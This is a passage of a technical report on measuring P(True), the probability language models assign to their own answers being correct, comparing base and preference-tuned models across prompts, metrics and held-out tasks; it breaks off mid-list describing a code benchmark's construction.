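# P(True) self-evaluation in base and preference-tuned language models on held-out tasks

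## What P(True) measures, and how base and preference-tuned models differ

P(True) is the probability a language model assigns to its own answer being correct. For example, a model might be asked who the third president of the United States was and answer "James Monroe". A researcher then shows the model the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability that the model's next word is "True". The correct answer is Thomas Jefferson, so a useful P(True) would be low here. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced the measure at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

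A reliable P(True) lets a system withhold or check a doubtful answer before anyone acts on it. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) used a closely related measure to decide when a model should look up a document before answering questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection. Making 58% of the look-ups achieved 95% of the largest available accuracy gain.

Researchers also use "confidence" for several other quantities. The probability of the answer's tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) is the chance that the model writes exactly that string, $p(y \mid x)=\prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for an answer $y$ to a question $x$. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers. Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "80% sure".

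These can differ even on easy questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence when asked for the capital of France. The probability of Paris is split among these strings. They propose a sampling-based measure that draws 50 answers, groups them by meaning and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. P(True) avoids the problem with less computation, because the model expresses its whole judgement in a single word. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can have good token probabilities and poor verbalized confidence, or the reverse, so a result about one measure is weak evidence about another.

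### Ranking answers and matching frequencies

P(True) scores can be good in two separate ways. Discrimination is how well they rank correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer $x^+$ scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one $x^-$:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr\big(s(x^+)>s(x^-)\big)$$

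Ties count as half. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect ranking earns 1.

Calibration is how closely the scores match frequencies: of the answers scored 0.8, 80% should be right. To measure it, researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the fraction correct, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

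The choice of bins affects ECE. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each of ten bins, while other groups use ten bins of equal width, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

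Lower is better, and a model that always gives 0.5 gets 0.25.

A made-up example shows how the three behave. A model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 of its answers a score of 0.80, and 80 of those are right. It gives the other 100 a score of 0.40, and 40 of those are right. We then keep the answers and change only the scores.

| Scores for the two groups | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
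| 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.97 and 0.27 (log-odds multiplied by 2.5) | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |

The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and multiplying them by a number above 1 pushes every score away from one half. This doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, because a strictly increasing function $f$ preserves that order, with $f(a)>f(b)$ exactly when $a>b$. It does change ECE, which compares the scores with how often the answers are correct. A constant score of 0.60 has a perfect ECE because the model is right 60% of the time overall, but it can't distinguish one answer from another. The Brier score penalises both this failure to distinguish answers and overconfidence.

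Real models show the same split between discrimination and calibration. Xie and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B, a small tuned model from Google, to judge its own TriviaQA answers with a yes or no. Its AUROC was 0.775, well above chance, but its ECE was 0.411, which is very poor.

However, AUROC can also suffer if scores crowd so close to 1 that rounding makes them equal, because the ranking is then lost along with the calibration. This is a concern for tuned models. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the larger tuned models often had probability-based confidence near 1, with little variation between answers.

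### How developers make the two kinds of model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of text. At each position in a very large body of writing, training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, which minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$. The models that Kadavath and colleagues studied had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, and each was trained on 850 billion tokens. A base model can answer questions because an answer is the likely continuation of a text in which a question is followed by the word "Answer".

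Instruction tuning trains a model further on example requests and good replies, typically with the same loss as pretraining. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and tuned the base model GPT-3 on their demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

Preference tuning trains a model further, with a different loss, toward replies that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank alternative replies to the same prompt, then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply a person would prefer. They then used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to push the language model toward replies with higher predicted reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).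 A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the separate reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

Many papers call any released chat model "instruction-tuned", whatever mixture of the two steps its developers used, which makes it harder to tell which step causes the damage.

### Why next-token training rewards calibrated probabilities

If a model's preferred answer to a certain kind of two-choice question is right 60% of the time, and the model assigns that answer probability $q$, its average loss is $-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q)$. This is 0.673 at $q=0.6$, 0.696 at $q=0.7$ and 1.85 at $q=0.99$. The loss is lowest when $q$ equals the true frequency, and unwarranted certainty raises it sharply.

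Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when its loss there can't be lowered by any adjustment of the form "whenever confidence is 70%, take some probability away from the top answer". To apply the theorem to actual models, they assume that pretraining already makes any easy improvements of this kind. The assumption is plausible, since it doesn't require the model to be optimal in any wider sense, but they have only partial proofs for it.

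Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a shorter derivation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Let $\hat p$ be the model's distribution over texts, $p$ the real one, and $A$ the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Multiply the model's probabilities in $A$ by a factor $s$ and renormalise. The loss changes by $-p(A)\log s+\log\big(s\,\hat p(A)+1-\hat p(A)\big)$, whose slope at $s=1$ is $\hat p(A)-p(A)$, the gap between how often the model produces texts in $A$ and how often they really occur. If the gap isn't zero, some small rescaling lowers the loss, so the gap is zero at a minimum. The result covers one threshold at a time, which Kalai and colleagues say is weaker than a low ECE.

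These arguments carry over to P(True) only to a limited extent. They concern text like the training text, and a question followed by a model's own guess and then a verdict of true or false is presumably rare on the web. Kadavath and colleagues found that without solved examples in the prompt, base models' P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 50%. The mechanism that Nakkiran and colleagues propose also requires a model to predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. A model cannot do this when it works through a maths problem in writing, and base models' sampling-based confidence was badly calibrated on such problems.

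### Why a learned reward need not

Nothing in a preference objective corresponds to that minimum at the true frequency. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start with the extreme case. If training maximises expected reward and nothing else, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single highest-reward text. RLHF in practice adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, with a coefficient $\beta$ that sets its strength, and the optimum becomes

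$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\exp\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the starting model gives two answers 0.6 and 0.4, and those are the correct frequencies. Let the reward model prefer the more popular answer by 1 point, with $\beta=0.5$. The preferred answer's odds grow by a factor of $e^2\approx 7.4$, and 0.6 turns into 0.92. If the raters liked that answer for its tone, it's still right 60% of the time.

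This doesn't prove that preference tuning always harms calibration. If the rewards were equal, the probabilities would not change, and if the reward tracked the truth, some of the shift would be justified. But the formula has no term that pulls probabilities back toward frequencies, and the reward is only a rough guide. Korbak and colleagues cite 72% agreement between annotators in the InstructGPT work.

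DPO has the same gap in a different form. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, Xie and colleagues write its loss as

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r(y)$ now stands for the reply's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the starting one. If raters split 70 to 30 on a pair, the average loss is lowest where $\sigma(\cdot)=0.7$. So DPO does fit a frequency, only it's the frequency of preference. With $\beta=0.1$, that 70–30 split calls for raising the preferred reply against the rejected one by a factor of $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800. Between two long replies, whose probabilities are tiny anyway, this may matter little. Between two one-word answers it turns an even split into near certainty.

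The measurements mostly agree with the theory: tuning often harms calibration, though the effect depends on the model and the task. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B using sampling-based confidence. The base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version with DPO on top, which was significantly miscalibrated. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports mixed results for sorting requests by what the user wants. Tuning raised the ECE of the predicted label in five of eight model pairs and lowered it in three, including Qwen2.5-7B, where it fell from 0.173 to 0.066.

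### Held-out tasks

A held-out task is one that appears nowhere in a model's instruction tuning, its preference tuning or the fitting of any correction to its confidence scores. New questions of a familiar kind don't qualify. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so their test prompts came from people who had contributed nothing to training, but the tasks could still overlap. Open question answering made up 12.4% of the prompts in their reward model's dataset, so a trivia test of InstructGPT would provide little evidence about how it handles tasks absent from its tuning.

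*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) provides the closest direct comparison of P(True) before and after tuning. It tests the base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. ECE was higher in the tuned version of every model, rising from 0.027 to 0.113 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.043 to 0.318 for Gemma 3 27B. However, the exam supplied the answers, whereas P(True) proper evaluates answers the model wrote. The comparison includes ECE and Brier scores but not AUROC.

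It is still unclear whether preference-tuned models can still judge their own answers on tasks that the tuning didn't cover. The answer could differ for ranking and for calibration. If tuning only stretches the scores, as multiplying the log-odds by 2.5 did in the table, the ranking stays the same, and temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by one fixed number, can undo the harm to calibration. If tuning changes the ranking, temperature scaling can't restore it.

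## How to ask a model whether its own answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues run the same base model twice. On the first run the model sees a question followed by "Answer:" and writes a reply, which they sample at temperature 1. Temperature is a number that divides the model's raw token scores, or logits, before they become probabilities. A value of 1 leaves the probabilities as training set them, so wrong answers turn up as often as the model really tends to produce them. On the second run the model sees the question again, now with its own reply and a choice between two verdicts:

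```
Question: Who was the third president of the United States?
Proposed Answer: James Monroe
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

Without having the model write anything, the researchers read how much probability it gives to "(A)" and to "(B)" as the next piece of text. P(True) is the share on "(A)". Some models split "(A)" into several tokens. The opening bracket is then the same for both options, so the researchers compare the letter after it.

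Kadavath and colleagues adopted this format after another one failed. Their largest models were well calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions, so they replaced the last option with "none of the above" to test whether a model could reject all the other options. Accuracy and calibration both fell. Even the 52-billion-parameter model avoided the new option, and 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help. Asking about one answer at a time worked much better. On a mix of correct options and randomly chosen wrong ones, the 52B model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

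But people wrote those options, and a model's own answers are harder to judge because its wrong answers are ones it already rated as likely. When Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size, the answers from smaller models were always easier to sort into right and wrong. The exam options that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models grade were therefore probably easier to judge than a model's own answers.

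The sampling temperature matters for a similar reason. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) computes P(True) for tuned open models on answers from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. This tests the scores on the answers a user would typically get. Sampling at temperature 1 also produces answers to which the model assigns low probability. These may be easier to reject, so AUROCs from the two set-ups shouldn't be compared directly.

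### Turning two probabilities into one score

The two verdicts rarely take up all of the probability, because the model could always continue in some other way. The usual remedy is to divide by their sum:

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{p(\text{True})}{p(\text{True})+p(\text{False})}$$

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this formula to the words "True" and "False" at the first position of the model's reply, with no lettered options.

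Words bring a complication that letters mostly avoid. A model's vocabulary often has separate tokens for "True" with and without a space in front, and another for "TRUE". Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds the variants together. Let $\mathcal T$ be the set of tokens that spell True, $\mathcal F$ the set that spell False, and $\ell_v$ the logit of token $v$. Then

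$$\ell_{\text{True}}=\log\sum_{v\in\mathcal T}e^{\ell_v},\qquad \ell_{\text{False}}=\log\sum_{v\in\mathcal F}e^{\ell_v},\qquad P(\text{True})=\sigma(\ell_{\text{True}}-\ell_{\text{False}})$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the same fraction as before. Turning logits into probabilities divides every $e^{\ell_v}$ by the same total, and the total cancels. The difference $\ell_{\text{True}}-\ell_{\text{False}}$ is the log-odds of True against False, which is the number that temperature scaling divides.

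Suppose a model assigns probability 0.42 to " True" with a space, 0.06 to "True" without one, 0.10 to " False" and 0.02 to "False". The sums are 0.48 for true and 0.12 for false, so the log-odds are $\log 4\approx1.39$ and P(True) is 0.80. A script that counted only the tokens without a space would give 0.06/0.08, or 0.75. The gap could be far larger for a model that puts nearly all of its probability for "True" on one spelling and splits "False" between two. Phalod also ends the prompt with a space after "Answer:" to make the next token more predictable.

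When the options are labeled with letters, a model may favor "(A)" regardless of the question. Moon asks each question twice, with True as the first option and then as the second, and averages the two scores. Suppose the model's log-odds for True would be 0.5 without this bias, and the bias adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. With True listed first the score is $\sigma(1.5)=0.82$, and with True listed second it is $\sigma(-0.5)=0.38$. The average is 0.60, close to the unbiased $\sigma(0.5)=0.62$. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues correct for a general bias toward certain labels by measuring each label's log-probability in a neutral prompt that leaves out the question, and subtracting it.

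Neither step makes the result a calibrated probability. Moon treats P(True) from tuned models as a raw score and recalibrates it on questions with known answers before comparing it with any threshold.

### How many solved examples to show

A base model continues text, so a prompt can use examples to show it how to judge an answer. Kadavath and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt with six completed judgements, covering two trivia questions, two sums and two sentences with a missing word. The proposed answer is right in three and wrong in the other three. The researchers say this was the first prompt they tried and that they didn't optimise it.

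They call results with this prompt "zero-shot", which can mislead because the term normally means that the prompt has no solved examples of the task at hand. That is true for Python functions and maths word problems, but the six examples in the prompt include arithmetic and trivia. The poorly calibrated scores near 50% that they describe as zero-shot also came from a prompt with these six examples.

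Their alternative is 20 examples from the same task, drawn at random from the test set. They found that more examples mainly improve calibration and do much less for AUROC. They don't explain this, but a plausible reason is that 20 graded answers show the model roughly how often answers on this task are right. Suppose a model assumes that half of all answers are correct when the true figure is 20%. It should start from odds of 1 to 4 rather than 1 to 1, so every score's odds should be divided by 4. A score of 0.8 becomes 0.5, and 0.5 becomes 0.2. This changes the scores but not their order, and AUROC depends only on the order.

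The arithmetic result fits this explanation. With the six-example prompt, almost all of the 52B model's arithmetic answers scored above 0.5, including wrong ones, but the scores still noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones.

On a task that no tuning has covered, the choice depends on how the scores will be used. If they only have to rank answers, the fixed prompt takes little compute and needs no labels. If readers will take a score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance that the answer is true, the base model needs graded examples from the new task, which someone has to produce. The 20 questions used for those examples should be left out of the scoring.

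Long answers are a partial exception. Kadavath and colleagues found that, among answers the model scored above 0.5, accuracy was higher with the fixed prompt than with 20 examples on HumanEval, where the model writes Python functions, and GSM8K, which contains school maths word problems. They suggest that the length of the answers may be responsible. By Brier score, however, 20 examples with comparison samples did best on every task. These results are compatible because the accuracy measure depends on which side of 0.5 each score falls, while the Brier score counts the error in every score.

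### Comparison samples, and why they help short answers most

Kadavath and colleagues also tried showing the model five of its own answers, sampled at temperature 1, before asking whether a particular one was true. The prompt lists the answers under "Here are some brainstormed ideas:". In their example about the third president, the list has Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model has to judge whether Monroe is correct.

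Showing the model a list of its own answers before asking whether one is true improved results considerably on all three tasks with short answers: arithmetic, TriviaQA, and Lambada, which asks for the missing last word of a passage. The gain was smaller on HumanEval and GSM8K. The list probably helps by showing the model how often its answers agree. If three of five answers to a sum are "37", the model has more evidence that 37 is correct than if it saw only one "37".

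The evidence is weaker for long answers, because five correct programs can all look different. Kadavath and colleagues found this in a separate test that used the entropy of a model's answers (a measure of how spread out they are) to predict which questions it could solve. On HumanEval, this method worked less well for larger models because they often wrote several different correct solutions. On GSM8K maths problems, the researchers showed the model full written solutions, although listing only the final numbers would be an obvious adaptation.

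Comparison samples could also mislead a model that keeps making the same mistake, since a list of five identical wrong answers is unlikely to lower its P(True) score. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two tuned models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, for three extra answers to each of 99 TriviaQA questions. All three extra answers repeated the original error in four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Sonnet's eight. They didn't put these answers into a True/False prompt, so their results show the risk but don't measure its effect on P(True).

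Kadavath and colleagues report results for the fixed prompt alone, the fixed prompt with comparison samples, and 20 examples with comparison samples, but not for 20 examples without comparison samples. We therefore can't tell from their results whether someone with 20 graded answers still needs the extra sampling. It requires generating five answers per question instead of one, which matters little for trivia but a lot for programs.

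### What changes when the model is tuned

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. A researcher can send a tuned model the plain prompt above, as if it were a base model, or wrap the prompt in the template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried both on their six tuned models. The average ECE of P(True) on MMLU was 0.272 without the template and 0.288 with it. The template raised ECE in Llama 3.1 70B and both Gemma 3 models but lowered it in Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen3 models. A study should use the same format throughout.

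A tuned model may also not start its reply with a verdict. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note that such models often open with a word like "Certainly" or "Sure". The formula still returns a number when this happens, and that number can look normal but mean very little. If "True" has a probability of 0.003 and "False" 0.001, P(True) is 0.75, although 99.6% of the probability went to other tokens.

The prompt can ask for a one-word reply, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* does, or the researcher can begin the model's reply with a phrase such as "The proposed answer is:" so that a verdict is the natural next word. It also helps to record the sum $p(\text{True})+p(\text{False})$ for every answer, because scores with a low sum should not be trusted.

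Models that reason at length before replying raise a harder problem. The probability of "True" after a chain of reasoning $r$ is $p(\text{True}\mid r)$, which depends on how that particular chain went. The model's overall judgement is the average over all the chains it might have written:

$$P(\text{True})=\sum_r p(r)\,p(\text{True}\mid r)$$

If every reasoning chain ends in a firm conclusion, a single run gives a score close to 0 or 1, even when the conclusion varies between runs. Averaging ten runs, seven of which end in "True", would give 0.7 but take ten times as much compute.

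Skipping the reasoning takes less compute, but it asks the model for a verdict in a way its training didn't prepare it for. Phalod did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which was distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On ARC-Challenge, a school science exam, the model's scores ranked its answers no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.49. We can't tell from this experiment whether the missing reasoning was the cause. The model also got only 28% of the questions right under Phalod's scoring.

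Many companies offer models only through a programming interface, and computing P(True) requires that interface to return the probabilities of several candidate tokens. *Operadic consistency* (2026) could compute it for nine of twelve models that reply without a reasoning stage. For the other three, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2, the researchers got only the probability of the most likely token. Their means of access was the limit even for Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta has released.

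If an interface returns only the top token's probability, that still puts bounds on P(True). When the top token is "True" at 0.9, "False" can have at most 0.1, so P(True) lies between 0.9 and 1. At 0.6 the range runs from 0.6 to 1, which is too wide to rank answers. If the interface returns no probabilities, a researcher can ask for the verdict many times and count how often it is "True". The standard error of this estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for $n$ verdicts, so for a true value of 0.8 it is 0.13 with 10 verdicts and 0.04 with 100. The counts estimate P(True) only if the provider samples at temperature 1, and the Claude Sonnet 5 interface that Meyer and colleagues used didn't accept a temperature setting.

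### Whose turn the answer appears in

Kadavath and colleagues point out that a language model typically gets no explicit signal of whether it or someone else wrote a piece of text. In their prompts, the proposed answer is just more text. A chat template does mark each passage as the user's or the model's. If a researcher asks "is that correct?" in the same conversation, the answer stays in the model's turn, but if they paste the question and answer into a new chat, the answer is in the user's turn.

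Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the difference. They gave tuned models the same questions with the same answers, in the model's turn or in the user's, and then asked for confidence. P(True) was higher on average when the answer stood in the model's turn, on every task they tried:

| Task and models | Rise in P(True) | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six open models | 0.158 | 0.098 |
| GSM8K, six open models | 0.195 | 0.142 |
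| TruthfulQA, six open models | 0.094 | 0.071 |
| MMLU without answer options, six open models | 0.075 | 0.063 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 0.076 | 0.077 |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-5.2 is a closed model from OpenAI. The effect varied a lot between models. On MMLU it ranged from 0.070 for Qwen3 30B to 0.312 for Gemma 3 4B.

The MMLU experiment put each of the four options in the model's turn, one at a time, including answers the model might never have chosen. The effect there comes from which turn the answer is in and doesn't require the model to have produced it. The scores are also far from real probabilities. Exactly one option is correct, so confidence over the four should add up to 100%. Across P(True) and two kinds of verbalized confidence, the average total was between 198% and 315% for answers in the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% for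 answers in the user's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think the models trust their own process and assume they wouldn't have given an answer without good reason. Their experiments don't test that explanation directly. The results are evidence against sycophancy, the tendency of tuned models to agree with the user, as the main influence, since it would make answers from the user score higher. The wording may also contribute, because the version that requested a written percentage asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

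Putting the answer in the user's turn is still sound practice and takes no extra work. On MMLU it cut the average ECE of P(True) for the tuned models from 0.288 to 0.190, compared with 0.096 for their base versions. For Llama 3.1 70B it removed the whole gap, bringing ECE down to 0.022. For Gemma 3 4B most of the gap remained, with an ECE of 0.403 compared with 0.021 for the base model. Moon's procedure also separates the verdict from the conversation that produced the answer, by asking for P(True) in a fresh chat.

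Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite this result as evidence that the conversational format causes part of the miscalibration in tuned models. The result supports this claim for the position of the answer, but less strongly for the template, which helped three of the six models when applied alone. Without AUROC figures, it's also unknown whether moving the answer changes how well a model ranks its answers.

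### Written percentages that go by the same name

Some recent papers use "P(True)" for a number that the model writes. Meyer and colleagues hold the model's answer fixed, ask in a second call how likely it is to be correct, and call the reply P(True). They state that they used no logits. In this report's terms, their measure is verbalized confidence obtained in a separate call.

P(True) and a written percentage can have very different calibration errors. With the answer in the model's own turn, the tuned models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested had an average ECE of 0.288 for P(True) and 0.608 for a written percentage, compared with 0.096 and 0.393 for the base models. The direction of the error can also differ. In Meyer and colleagues' test, DeepSeek Flash was underconfident: its second-call scores averaged 0.776, although 90.9% of its answers were right. Mistaking that average for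 a token probability could lead a reader to conclude that tuning makes P(True) too low, whereas the token-based evidence on tuned open models mostly suggests that it is too high.

The quickest way to tell which score a paper reports is to check the prompt. If the prompt ends in a choice between two verdicts and the paper gives a formula with two token probabilities, the score is P(True) in the original sense. If the prompt asks for a percentage or a number between 0 and 1, the score is verbalized confidence, whatever the paper calls it. When the prompt is missing, the list of models helps, because a score for a model whose interface returns no token probabilities must come from written numbers or repeated sampling. The score values can also help, since written scores tend to cluster at round values such as 0.95.

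Using log-probabilities doesn't necessarily mean that a method takes its confidence scores from token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, for example, compute the log-probability of every reply from "0%" to "100%", select the most probable one, and use the percentage it states as the model's confidence.

A paper can label the written probability and the token probability correctly and still compare them unfairly. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* gets the written probability by adding a message to the conversation in which the model answered, but it gets the token probability from a new prompt containing the question and a "Proposed answer". The written score therefore refers to an answer in the model's own turn, while the token score apparently doesn't. Because the turn matters so much in tuned models, the position of the answer could explain some of any difference between the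 two scores.

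## How to choose tasks that tuning has not covered

A model can be exposed to a test task through its pretraining text, its tuning data, or solved examples in the prompt. These exposures affect P(True) differently, so a study should report each of them.

Exposure during pretraining is the hardest kind to rule out. TriviaQA dates from 2017, Lambada from 2016, and GSM8K and HumanEval from 2021, so the training data of current base models probably includes many of the questions with their answers. A model that has memorized an answer can be right and confident without evaluating it. But a base model and the chat model built from it share their pretraining data, so this exposure doesn't by itself favor either one in a comparison.

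If tuning covered a task, comparing the base and tuned models on it favors the tuned model, because only that model has trained on the task. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on example requests, with and without the maths examples in their mixture. It solved 76.2% of GSM8K problems with them and 64.1% without them. Any P(True) result on GSM8K from the model tuned with the maths examples therefore describes a task it has trained on.

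Prompt exposure leaves the weights alone but still tells the model something about the task.

### Solved examples from the test set

Kadavath and colleagues got their best P(True) results with comparison samples and 20 graded examples from the test set. The prompt doesn't reveal the answer if the question being tested isn't among the 20, but the results still describe a base model on a task for which someone has already graded 20 answers. The fixed six-example prompt comes closer to testing an unfamiliar task with HumanEval and GSM8K, but not with arithmetic, trivia or Lambada, which its examples resemble.

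A model may also see solved examples when it answers the questions, before it judges its answers. For their P(IK) experiments, Kadavath and colleagues put ten solved examples before each trivia, Lambada, arithmetic and GSM8K question to get answers in a format that could be scored automatically. They used none for Python functions. Even when researchers describe their P(True) prompt as zero-shot, the model may have seen solved examples in the answering prompt, so they should publish both prompts.

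Someone measuring P(True) on an unfamiliar task can use graded examples from unrelated tasks, which still show a base model how to format a verdict. If the goal is to measure how much 20 labels from the unfamiliar task would help, the examples should come from that task's training split.

### What published tuning data contains

Most companies don't publish their tuning data, so outsiders can't check which tasks it covers. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Lambert and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released the data for each later stage. They used 939,344 prompts for instruction tuning and drew on 425,145 for preference tuning with DPO. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used 29,946 prompts and rewarded the model only when a program confirmed that its reply was correct. They also released the model after each stage, so researchers can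 test P(True) before and after preference tuning.

Here is what their documentation shows about the five tasks that Kadavath and colleagues used for P(True):

| Task | What the Tülu 3 tuning data contains | Held out? |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7,473 problems from its training split, plus about 50,000 synthetic school maths problems | No |
| HumanEval | About 142,000 other coding exercises, after a filter for the test problems | No, though the test problems should be new |
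| TriviaQA | Unknown, because the developers didn't filter for it | Unknown |
| Lambada | Unknown, for the same reason | Unknown |
| Arithmetic | No separate set of plain sums, but about 334,000 maths problems | Doubtful |

GSM8K is the clearest case of a task that tuning has covered. During reinforcement learning, each GSM8K training problem came with the eight solved examples that evaluators usually put before the test problems, so the final model had practiced both the task and its standard test prompt. The version released after DPO had not gone through reinforcement learning, but it had already trained on the synthetic school problems.

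Removing test questions from the tuning data isn't enough to make a task held-out. Lambert and colleagues found that one public coding dataset, Evol CodeAlpaca, overlapped with 70.7% of the HumanEval problems. They removed the matching examples and kept the rest, which numbered over 107,000. A high score on HumanEval is then less likely to come from memorised solutions, but the model has still been tuned to write short Python functions.

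Benchmark questions can end up in tuning data by accident, because people paste them into chatbots and developers then train on the logs. In LMSys Chat 1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, Lambert and colleagues found overlaps with 17.7% of HumanEval and 8.9% of GSM8K. They left that collection out of their own tuning data but included 100,000 conversations from a similar one, WildChat.

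If the tuning data covered TriviaQA or Lambada, the most likely source is FLAN v2, which supplied 89,982 of the instruction-tuning prompts. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a merger of earlier collections with 1,836 tasks, many of them older question-answering and reading datasets, so it could easily include trivia questions. The share of FLAN also changes between releases. *DynamixSFT* (2025) puts the earlier Tülu 2 mixture at about 320,000 examples, of which 100,000 came from FLAN, so a task held out from one version may not be held out from another. Because the data is public, a researcher can search it for the test questions before using them.

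### How well filters find copied questions

Lambert and colleagues counted a test question as overlapping if more than half of its tokens lay in runs of eight tokens that also appeared in a single training prompt. This caught maths problems that differed only in their numbers. They also tried comparing meanings with embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a question that was merely similar, so a reworded question can get through.

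They searched only the prompts, because developers often replace the replies with new ones. This search can miss benchmark questions in FLAN, because Longpre and colleagues added examples with the input and output swapped, so that a model might receive an answer and have to write the question in its reply. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a filter that searches every part of each conversation, including the model's replies. For a mixture of nine million examples, its developers took about 20 eight-word phrases from each benchmark question and dropped any example that contained at least half of a question's phrases.

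A filter that searches for shared eight-word phrases can miss very short questions, such as "What is 13 plus 88?", which has only five words. Searching for the exact question works better for sums and short trivia questions. These filters also cover only the benchmarks that the developers intended to report, so the tuning data may still contain many copies of a task missing from that list.

### Building a task from scratch

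Arithmetic is the easiest task to build, because a program can write both the questions and the answers. If the program is correct, the answer key contains no mistakes. Kadavath and colleagues' Mixed-Arithmetic set has 19 types of question, covering addition and subtraction with one to five digits, multiplication with one to three digits, sums of five numbers, and two-step problems such as "What is 622 * 363 - 596?".

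Arithmetic questions are more likely to be new when the numbers are longer. There are only 100 ways to multiply two single digits, and the web contains all of them many times over. There are 810,000 ways to multiply two three-digit numbers and 8.1 billion ways to add two five-digit ones, so a freshly drawn question of either kind is very unlikely to have appeared anywhere. However, tuning on hundreds of thousands of maths problems still covers arithmetic as a skill. To get further from the tuning data, a researcher could define a new operation in the question, for example by letting a # b mean 3a − 2b and asking for 47 # 15. The answer, 111, is as easy to check as an ordinary sum.

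Mixing easy and hard question types can inflate AUROC. Suppose a model gets 95% of one-digit sums right and 5% of three-digit multiplications, with 100 questions of each. It gives every answer of the first type the same high P(True) and every answer of the second type the same low one. The AUROC is 0.95, although the scores reflect only which type is harder and don't separate right answers from wrong ones within a type. Calculated separately, the AUROC for each type would be 0.5. This effect may also help explain why a P(IK) score trained on trivia alone could sort arithmetic questions in Kadavath and colleagues' tests.

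For code, Kadavath and colleagues wanted a larger test than HumanEval, so they built one from real software:

1. They collected Python repositories from GitHub that had at least one file with "test" in its name.
2. They ran each repository's tests and recorded which lines of code the tests executed.
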